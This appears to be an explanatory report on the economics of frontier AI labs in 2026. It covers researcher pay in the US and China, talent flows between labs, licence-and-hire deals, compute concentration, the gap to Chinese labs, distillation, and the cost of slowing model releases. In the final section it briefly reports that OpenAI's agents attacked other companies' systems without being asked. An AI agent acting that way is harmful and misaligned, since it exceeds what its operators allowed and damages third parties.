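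| Well-known specialists | more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($740,000) | Dozens at each company |
| Other front-line researchers | 2–3 million yuan ($300,000–450,000) | The largest group |

Doctoral interns in the main research areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, or about $740 to $890. Two years earlier, such interns earned an average of about 10,000 yuan a month.

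These packages also include stock. A doctoral student who joined ByteDance on 6 million yuan a year described a mix of cash, company options, bonuses and "Doubao shares", named after ByteDance's chatbot. Only staff in its AI businesses receive these shares. ByteDance sets a price for them and offers to buy them back, so staff can turn them into cash without a stock-market listing. Staff can also choose to take more of their bonus or other pay in Doubao shares.

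Some reported pay rises are probably increases in a company's total pay budget. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had offered rises of up to 150% and bonuses of about 35%. Wallstreetcn gives almost the same numbers for ByteDance, but as increases in the company's total spending on raises and bonuses. If Stan's figures come from those totals, a typical employee's raise was much smaller than 150%.

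Chinese chip companies are also giving stock to ordinary staff. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, has granted shares to 944 employees, about 85% of its workforce, under a plan that runs to 2028. It also released shares to 124 core staff, worth an average of 5.57 million yuan ($828,000) per person. One of its incentive plans pays out only if the company reaches about $14.8 billion in revenue, so employees who stay for years could still miss the payout.

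## Why would one researcher be worth so much, and does money decide where they work?

A package of $100 million over four years costs a lab $25 million a year, about 19 times what Anthropic spends on its average employee. Labs will pay that because leading researchers decide how to use computing that costs billions of dollars a year. They choose which experiments to run, how large to make a model and what data to train it on.

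### When does a $25 million researcher pay off?

Research skill and compute are what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. This is because a lab can apply a better method to every chip it has. If a researcher finds a way to get the same result with 1% less computing, a university group that spends $1 million a year on compute saves $10,000, while a lab that spends $12 billion saves $120 million.

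This gives a simple break-even rule. A hire pays off if:

efficiency gain > yearly pay ÷ yearly research compute

Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of research compute in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. A researcher who costs $25 million a year therefore has to make that compute about 0.2% more productive. At a lab with much less compute, the same person has to achieve far more:

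| Yearly pay | Gain needed with $12 billion of research compute | Gain needed with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million (Anthropic's average cost per employee) | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| $25 million | 0.21% | 5% |
| $62.5 million (Matt Deitke's reported package at Meta) | 0.52% | 12.5% |

The rule assumes that making compute 1% more productive is worth 1% of the compute bill. That is about right for a lab that buys compute until another dollar of it would return only a dollar. Anthropic has wanted more compute than it could get, so extra compute is probably worth more to it than the price, which would make the true threshold lower. But Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted chips regardless, so the gain comes as extra research rather than cash.

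### Why the rule is hard to apply

No lab can reliably measure a gain of 0.2%. Many people contribute to each model, and a lab can't train the same model again without one of them to see the difference. The lab has to guess what a researcher will add before making the offer, and it may never find out whether the guess was right.

The rule also leaves out the next-best candidate. Suppose a star would make $12 billion of compute 1% more productive, which is worth $120 million a year. Another researcher would achieve 0.9%, worth $108 million, for $2 million a year. The star adds only $12 million more but costs $23 million more, so the lab should hire the cheaper researcher. To justify the extra pay, the star would have to beat the other researcher by about 0.19 percentage points, which is much harder than achieving a total gain of 0.2%.

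A lab also can't apply the rule separately to each person it hires. A hundred researchers on $25 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year and need to produce a combined gain of 21%. Their improvements would often overlap, because two people may solve the same problem.

### Superstars, recipes and rivals

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. His theory requires that customers prefer one great performance to several mediocre ones, and that the performer can reach a much larger audience at little extra cost, as singers can through recordings. Training methods fit both conditions fairly well. Ten average ideas rarely make up for one very good one, and a lab can use a good method on 100,000 chips almost as easily as on 1,000.

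But music fans can hear which singer they prefer, while labs struggle to tell which researcher is better. They probably rely heavily on reputation, which favours people whose names are on famous papers.

Some of the pay also buys knowledge that a company never wrote down. Chinese researchers call this the "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn. It includes the model's size, the mix of data, the order of training steps and the small tricks that a team learned from failed runs. One headhunter told the site that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a very large model. ByteDance paid more than 10 million yuan a year for Zhou Chang, who had led similar work at Alibaba. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou with helping ByteDance catch up in models that handle images and video.

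Recipes lose their value as they spread, and each researcher who changes jobs takes that knowledge to another company. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of applicants.

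A lab may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor. Suppose a researcher would add $30 million a year at either of two labs, and each lab would lose $20 million a year if the other hired them. Each lab should be willing to pay up to $50 million a year, although the researcher adds only $30 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that this fear of loss largely sets the price of top researchers.

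An employee of a large Chinese company told Wallstreetcn that the company had listed the ten most important people on a competitor's model team and tried to hire each of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help find investors, since that would weaken the competitor too. This is a single anonymous account, but ByteDance seems to take the threat seriously. It keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other.

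Star researchers also attract other researchers. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. A lab that hires one famous researcher may therefore get several good ones, a benefit that isn't included in the break-even rule.

### Who is moving where?

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported its results. The table combines them with two-year retention rates from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), which are older and cover all kinds of employee:

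| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Staff who stayed at least two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported | 64% |

Hires per departure is a misleading measure of loyalty because it depends so much on growth. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten, so researchers at both are equally likely to leave. If one lab grows by 150%, it has to hire 160 people, or 16 for each departure. If the other grows by 20%, it has to hire 30, or three for each departure.

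DeepMind's decline is probably too large to be explained by growth alone. Its ratio was 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many people were still at a lab two years after joining, which is a better test of loyalty. But the people in its 2025 figures had joined by about early 2023, when Anthropic was very small. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no newer retention rates for the labs. SignalFire found that DeepMind engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to move to Anthropic as the reverse. Bloomberg was still citing that ratio in June 2026, according to The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*.

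### Did Meta lose more researchers than it hired?

宁明亮Seerning reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, citing an August 2026 count by People in AI, a company that analyses LinkedIn profiles. The count put Meta's yearly turnover at about 19%, the highest of the four labs compared. SignalFire puts turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%.

The count relies on LinkedIn profiles and on keywords that pick out researchers. People can be slow to update their profiles, and a keyword search could miss the many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who have the vague title "member of technical staff". 宁明亮Seerning warns that the numbers are good only for rough comparisons, so a net loss of seven people is effectively no change.

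Zeki's figure of three hires per departure at Meta seems to contradict this, but it covers all of 2025 and more kinds of job. Meta also went through layoffs and forced reassignments in the meantime, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* attributes many departures to them. Some of the 785 may therefore have lost their jobs, and most were probably ordinary research scientists rather than people on $100 million packages. The count is decent evidence of high turnover at Meta, but it doesn't show that the largest packages failed to keep people.

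People in AI also found that Anthropic's researchers had been there for a median of 0.8 years. Investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate for all of Anthropic's staff is about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). These short tenures mainly reflect rapid hiring. If a lab grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its staff must be new, even if nobody leaves. But People in AI found that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers were new, which implies that roughly a third of those it had a year earlier had left or changed job titles. That is about five hires per departure, far fewer than Zeki's 22. Anthropic's lead over the other labs is therefore much less certain than Zeki's figure suggests.

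### Buying a company for its staff

When a lab wants a whole team, it can buy their company or sign a licence-and-hire deal. Google did the former in 2013, when it bought a start-up from the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton, who joined Google with two graduate students, according to Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. More recently, buyers have preferred to license the technology and hire the people:

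| Start-up and date | Buyer | Price | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft | about $650 million | Nearly all staff | Staff options became almost worthless |
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon | about $330 million | Most staff | Investors got their money back |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | about $2.7 billion | Both founders and many researchers | Bankruptcy in October 2026 |
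| Scale AI, June 2025 | Meta | $14.3 billion for 49% | Founder Alexandr Wang and part of his team | Scale laid off about 14% of its staff a month later |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | about $2.4 billion | The core team | Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

Google and Character.AI considered a full purchase but concluded that regulators would probably block it, according to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024). With these deals, buyers can usually avoid the long merger review that a full purchase would require. The US Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that it would review them, and the Justice Department is investigating the largest, in which Nvidia paid $20 billion to license chip technology from Groq. Neither had announced a result by early November.

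These prices aren't a good guide to what a researcher is worth. Nvidia paid for the rights to a chip design, and Meta paid for nearly half of a working data business. Adept and Inflection were struggling to raise enough money, so their buyers were partly rescuing them. The fees also went mostly to investors, while the people who moved negotiated their pay separately.

Staff who stay behind can receive little because investors usually get their money back first. If investors put $500 million into a start-up and it receives a $650 million licence fee, option holders get at most $150 million, before debts and other costs. Inflection's early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, according to an analysis by the venture firm Founder Collective that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Staff whose options were priced for a $4 billion company got almost nothing.

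Character.AI's decline took two years and had other causes. It faced lawsuits accusing its chatbots of pushing children to self-harm, and its next chief executive left for Disney a month before the bankruptcy, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In December it agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge still has to approve the sales, which total less than 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

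Google didn't keep what it had paid for, either. Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder it most wanted back, left for OpenAI in June 2026.

### Does money decide where researchers work?

Money decides which labs can compete. Fortune (2026) reported that young labs can't afford to pay many employees the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer, and that researchers may see the young labs' stock as riskier. By August 2026, Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year, despite its $12 billion valuation. Three of them, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng, went back to OpenAI. Metz moved to Meta later in the year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

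Researchers also cite access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to choose a technical approach, according to Axios. Access to compute is a valuable benefit. Anthropic's $12 billion of research compute comes to about $2.3 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, more than the average cost of employing them. Shortly before Shazeer left Google, the company moved computing power from his project to a DeepMind team in London, according to The Insider. Google said this was to improve coordination. The timing suggests that losing the computing power mattered to him, but he could also expect to gain from OpenAI's stock.

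At DeepMind, current and former staff complained that the lab had turned from open-ended science to products. It had also made publishing harder, delaying some sensitive papers by six months. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". But the same group also mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that could rise when those companies listed. People may emphasise nobler reasons to reporters, so interviews probably understate the role of money.

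Departures from labs that pay well are better evidence, but often ambiguous. Meta began offering large stock grants to senior engineers who resigned to join Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Some turned down more than $1 million to go to Anthropic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Anthropic's shares more than tripled in price between February and the November listing, so an engineer who expected a rise anywhere near that large could have rejected Meta's offer for purely financial reasons, not because of Anthropic's mission.

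The same problem affects Anthropic's best-known claim that its staff are loyal. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta hadn't approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He said employees were staying anyway, but some of them had stock worth nearly 15 times as much by the listing. By 2026 Amodei was worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios.

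Andrew Tulloch's case is harder to explain by pay alone. He joined Meta in October 2025, after reports that it had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he was leaving by September 2026, and had waited only for Meta to launch its new Muse models. His final terms aren't public, but a package spread over several years would have paid only a small part by then. Several other expensive recruits also left Meta quickly.

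Pay therefore seems to matter most in deciding which offers a researcher takes seriously. Once several labs offer enough to make someone rich, the choice can depend on other things, such as the available computing power, future colleagues and, for some, safety. Non-compete agreements can also limit their choices. Jumper has a long one, which is legal in Britain, so he can't start at Anthropic until 2027.

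### Will AI make top researchers cheaper?

AI can raise or lower researchers' pay, depending on which part of the work it does. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the research direction, each person's choices affect more work and become more valuable. If AI also chooses the direction well, labs will need fewer people to do it.

So far the evidence mostly points to higher pay for experienced people and less demand for beginners. Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that code submissions per engineer rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Junior staff made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 but only 9% by mid-2026. In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond, so human attention had become the bottleneck.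 Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from showing that it makes staff more productive, and more code submissions don't necessarily mean better research. Still, the smaller share of junior hires shows that the company is acting on the belief that Claude makes its staff more productive.

Other technology companies show a similar pattern. SignalFire found that entry-level hiring at 12 large ones was about 65% below its 2019 level, while the most senior non-managing engineers now earn as much as directors or more. Research engineers' share of engineering jobs has risen 28% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But some of the fall in junior hiring came before AI could do much of the work, because companies had overhired in 2021 and 2022. In China, by contrast, intern pay is rising sharply.

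If labs keep hiring so few beginners, they will have fewer experienced researchers to choose from in a few years. That would raise senior researchers' pay further, unless AI can do their work by then.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that many in the industry see only a short window before models start improving on their own, and OpenAI rehired Weng to work on such self-improvement. Researchers who expect their skills to lose value within a few years have good reason to move now and to ask for money early rather than stock that vests over four years. The labs also have reason to pay, since they think the next few years may decide who leads the field. The belief that AI will soon replace top researchers may therefore be raising their pay today.

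## Can a company compete without this much money?

Young labs struggle to match the richest labs' pay, and the cost of computing could shut them out. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of training leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. The main evidence against this view comes from Chinese labs, which spend far less than the American leaders but whose models trail by only a few months.

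### Who uses the world's AI computing?

Labs rarely say how many chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) works out approximate totals from power figures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Likely range | Share of world total |
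|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. That estimate, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), allows three months to install chips after their sale. If installation took six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs used about half of them. Much of the rest probably went to smaller labs, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and systems that choose adverts and social media posts.

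Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing they used.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that 70% of new AI capacity, measured by power, is going into the US and less than 10% into China. In 2022, the US share was 45% to 50% and China's was 30% to 35%.

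### Will two companies hold most of it by 2028?

Patel gave those estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026. He predicted that the two labs would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. The table works through his figures, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025:

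| Period | New capacity worldwide | Share going to the two labs | New capacity for the two labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 30 gigawatts | 11% | 3.3 gigawatts |
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | 30% | 9 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 45% | 22.5 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 70 gigawatts | 75% | 52.5 gigawatts |
| Total | 180 gigawatts | just under half | 87 gigawatts |

Newer chips do several times more work per watt, and the labs would hold most of the newest ones, so they would have more than half of the actual computing power. But this prediction depends on the labs taking more than half of the capacity added in 2028. Otherwise, their share of every year's chips would be half or less, and they couldn't reach a majority however much better the new chips were.

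Patel expects the labs to take 70% of new capacity in 2028 by outbidding everyone else. Computing usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. They could afford that only if they kept releasing models that were clearly better than everyone else's, and he warned that safety concerns and regulation might prevent those releases. Google, Meta and Amazon would also have to be willing to sell that much capacity.

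The case for OpenAI weakened in the autumn. Patel had mentioned a belief that the company could start making a profit in the third quarter, but it made another large operating loss, and its revenue then stalled. Anthropic is in a better position to outbid others. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs' share of the world's computing grows more slowly than in Patel's. If they started with 20% and their computing grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 47% at the end of 2028 and about 80% two years later.

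### What does a leading model cost to train?

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. Patel's figures give a similar result for Anthropic's Mythos. Its pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That comes to at most about $330 million at $10 million a year per megawatt, or $500 million at $15 million.

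OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably cost more. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published how long the training run took, but at $3 an hour per chip, a 90-day run would cost about $650 million and a 165-day run nearly $1.2 billion. Epoch AI used this range of durations for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online next. The 2024 prediction of a $1 billion run by 2027 therefore looks about right.

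The final run is only a small part of the cost. Before it, a lab tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending in one year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
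| Z.ai (also called Zhipu), 2024–25 | $216 million | 12% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 23% |

If these shares also hold for a run that costs $330 million to $500 million, the research behind it costs between $1.4 billion and $5 billion. A newcomer that could pay only for the run would have to know in advance which methods work.

Long-term contracts also make it harder for a newcomer to get compute. Anthropic can sign the kind of contract that neoclouds borrow against, but a start-up with no revenue usually can't. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases, between the end of June and its October filing. A newcomer has to compete for the remaining capacity, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had already risen about 30% this year.

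### How far behind are the Chinese labs?

Estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to eight months, partly because they use different tests and dates:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.
- In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.
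- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which put the gap at a couple of weeks.

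The last estimate is the weakest because it relies on one company's model at launch. All four estimates compare publicly available models, so they probably understate the gap to the strongest American models. Patel said in August that the best model in the world had finished training in February and that its maker had still not released it.

Chinese labs compete with far less computing power. Patel estimates that the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, except ByteDance, which has much more. Anthropic should have more than five gigawatts by the end of this year, 25 to 50 times as much. Frontier labs' computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, so if model quality depended on computing power alone, the Chinese labs would be more than two years behind.

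Chinese labs are much closer than that partly because a single training run uses only a small share of a large lab's computing. Mythos's pre-training would have fitted on about 200 megawatts, roughly all that a leading Chinese lab has. Such a lab could probably train one model of that size, but would have almost nothing left for experiments or customers. Chinese labs also copy what works. They can read published research, study how leading models behave and skip experiments that others have already run.

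Customers buy Chinese models because they are cheap. In mid-July, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between AI models, came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). Despite this popularity, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

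### How much of the gap comes from chips?

The US bans sales of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China. Training a model on Chinese chips takes two to four times as much computing power, according to Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, that would put a lab about six months to a year behind.

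Epoch AI found from more than 1,600 job advertisements that most Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia, so they avoid the full penalty. They use chips sold before the export rules tightened, weaker versions made for China, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Epoch AI's trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Some companies are moving to Chinese chips anyway. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors.

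Chinese AI chips are both scarce and weak. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and to get nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then have about 200 times as much total computing power. For 2028, the forecast is 11 times the memory and nine times the computing per gigabyte, which would give Nvidia about 100 times the total.

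Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows that money alone can't close the gap in computing. It cost $6.4 billion and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is $38 billion a gigawatt, not much less than at a typical American site, but it provides about half as much computing per megawatt as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

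Money limits the smaller Chinese labs more. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less on a year's research computing than one leading American training run costs. Patel also thinks Chinese investors are less willing than American ones to back start-ups. No one can reliably measure how much of the gap comes from a lack of chips and how much from a lack of money, but the lack of chips probably matters more for rich companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which could afford to buy many more of them.

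From 19 November 2026, the US requires companies to have a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Until then, a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips overseas without importing any. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it could no longer rent these chips at all. If that is right, chips rented abroad have been a large part of why Moonshot is so close to the leading labs.

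### The dispute over distillation

American officials say Chinese labs have kept up largely through distillation. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Denain and Wu. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

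Distillation certainly happens, but it is much less clear how much of China's AI progress it explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Quartz noted that the American accusers had released no evidence of how much of China's progress came from distillation.

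A lab that copies others should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research budget. In Denain and Wu's spending data, MiniMax's 23% share fits this, but Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies, this is weak evidence at best.

If distillation matters a lot, Chinese labs can stay close behind the frontier but will struggle to pass it, because they depend on someone else building the better model first. Blocking distillation would then widen the gap. But researchers can also learn from published papers and from open-weight models, which labs can't withdraw once people have downloaded them.

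### SpaceX: plenty of computing, a rival as tenant

xAI had a great deal of computing before it had many customers. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only major standalone lab that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It now rents its whole Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. The site held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI had used at the end of 2025.

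At the prices Patel gives, it made sense for SpaceX to rent out its compute. It can charge $25 million to $40 million a year for a megawatt, which Patel says could repay the cost of building within a year. Using the same megawatt for its own Grok models would pay better only if Grok earned more than the rent. Anthropic's models do earn more, so it can afford the rent. Both companies would be using the same chips, so the difference comes from their models and customers.

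SpaceX still plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and from 2027 it can take back, at short notice, the capacity it rents to Anthropic. Patel considers SpaceX and Meta the only plausible candidates for third place, because both build data centres before finding a customer. SpaceX's computing capacity has earned it income and given it another chance to catch up, but hasn't made Grok a strong rival to Claude.

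Meta's experience is similar. At the end of 2025 it owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, though Meta used much of it to choose which adverts and posts to show users. Meta was still spending heavily to catch up.

### Safe Superintelligence: a famous founder and little computing

Safe Superintelligence had raised only about $3 billion by late 2025, despite its high valuation. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued in an interview that November that the gap with larger labs was smaller than it looked, because they spend much of their computing on serving customers and building products.

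Anthropic's accounts don't support him very well, since most of its computing goes to research rather than to serving customers. In the first half of 2026 alone, it spent nearly twice as much on research compute as the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

But $3 billion is more than 20 times what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, and it might cover the research behind one leading model. A small lab could therefore test an unusual idea thoroughly, as Sutskever wants to do, but would have little money for a second attempt if the first failed. If the idea worked, the lab would still need far more computing to sell the result widely, and would probably have to raise money or rent computing from its competitors. A young lab can also lose founders to richer companies before it has much to sell, as happened at Thinking Machines.

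### What have competition authorities found?

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They said the cloud companies had received shares in the labs, a portion of the labs' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the labs' other deals. The labs had to spend much of the invested money on their partners' clouds.

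The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and engineers, make it costly for the labs to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about competitors. They described these as possible effects and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and decided it couldn't investigate any of them as a merger. In 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small for Amazon's deal to qualify. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It stressed that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

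These decisions are a poor guide to the partnerships of 2026. Anthropic now takes in more every three days than it did in all of 2024, so its sales would probably no longer be too small. The cloud companies have also invested far more since then, but mostly in non-voting shares, which makes it harder for an authority to show that they have gained control.

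## Do the spending commitments make it harder to slow down?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave as reasons that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems without being asked to. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI unit endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

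One explanation is that the labs have promised too much money to slow down. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of a lab's computing costs are fixed, because it has to pay its main suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. Its revenue depends on how much customers use. Anthropic warned that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
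2. New models bring in the revenue. Anthropic told investors that a steady run of overlapping releases is a natural part of staying at the frontier, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which relays a Reuters account of the draft prospectus.
3. A lab that delays a model therefore loses revenue while its bills stay the same.
4. Its rivals gain. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported.

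In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some contract terms on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### What would a three-month delay cost?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. Another 47% would bring it to about $24.9 billion. If Anthropic postponed its next models and its revenue stayed flat, it would forgo about $8 billion in one quarter. Its compute contracts would cost about $18 billion either way.

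The lost profit would be smaller, about $5.3 billion, because Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing in the first half of the year. The loss would equal roughly 2% of its $250 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The $8 billion figure is probably too high for the current quarter. October's run-rate implies revenue of about $20 billion, up nearly 20%, and a flat quarter would bring in only about $3 billion less than that. But revenue could also fall, because most of it comes from recent models and customers can move their spending quickly.

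Shareholders would lose more from a delay than the company's cash flow suggests. If a delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by three months and changed nothing else, the company would be worth about 2.3% less to an investor who wants the 9.74% yearly return that Damodaran assumed. At December's price, that is about $50 billion. Anthropic's valuation moved by far more than that within days in November, so shareholders could probably tolerate one such delay, but losing customers for good would be much worse.

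The commitments put much more pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic, at least for now, because OpenAI already spends about twice what it earns.

### Why a joint slowdown costs less

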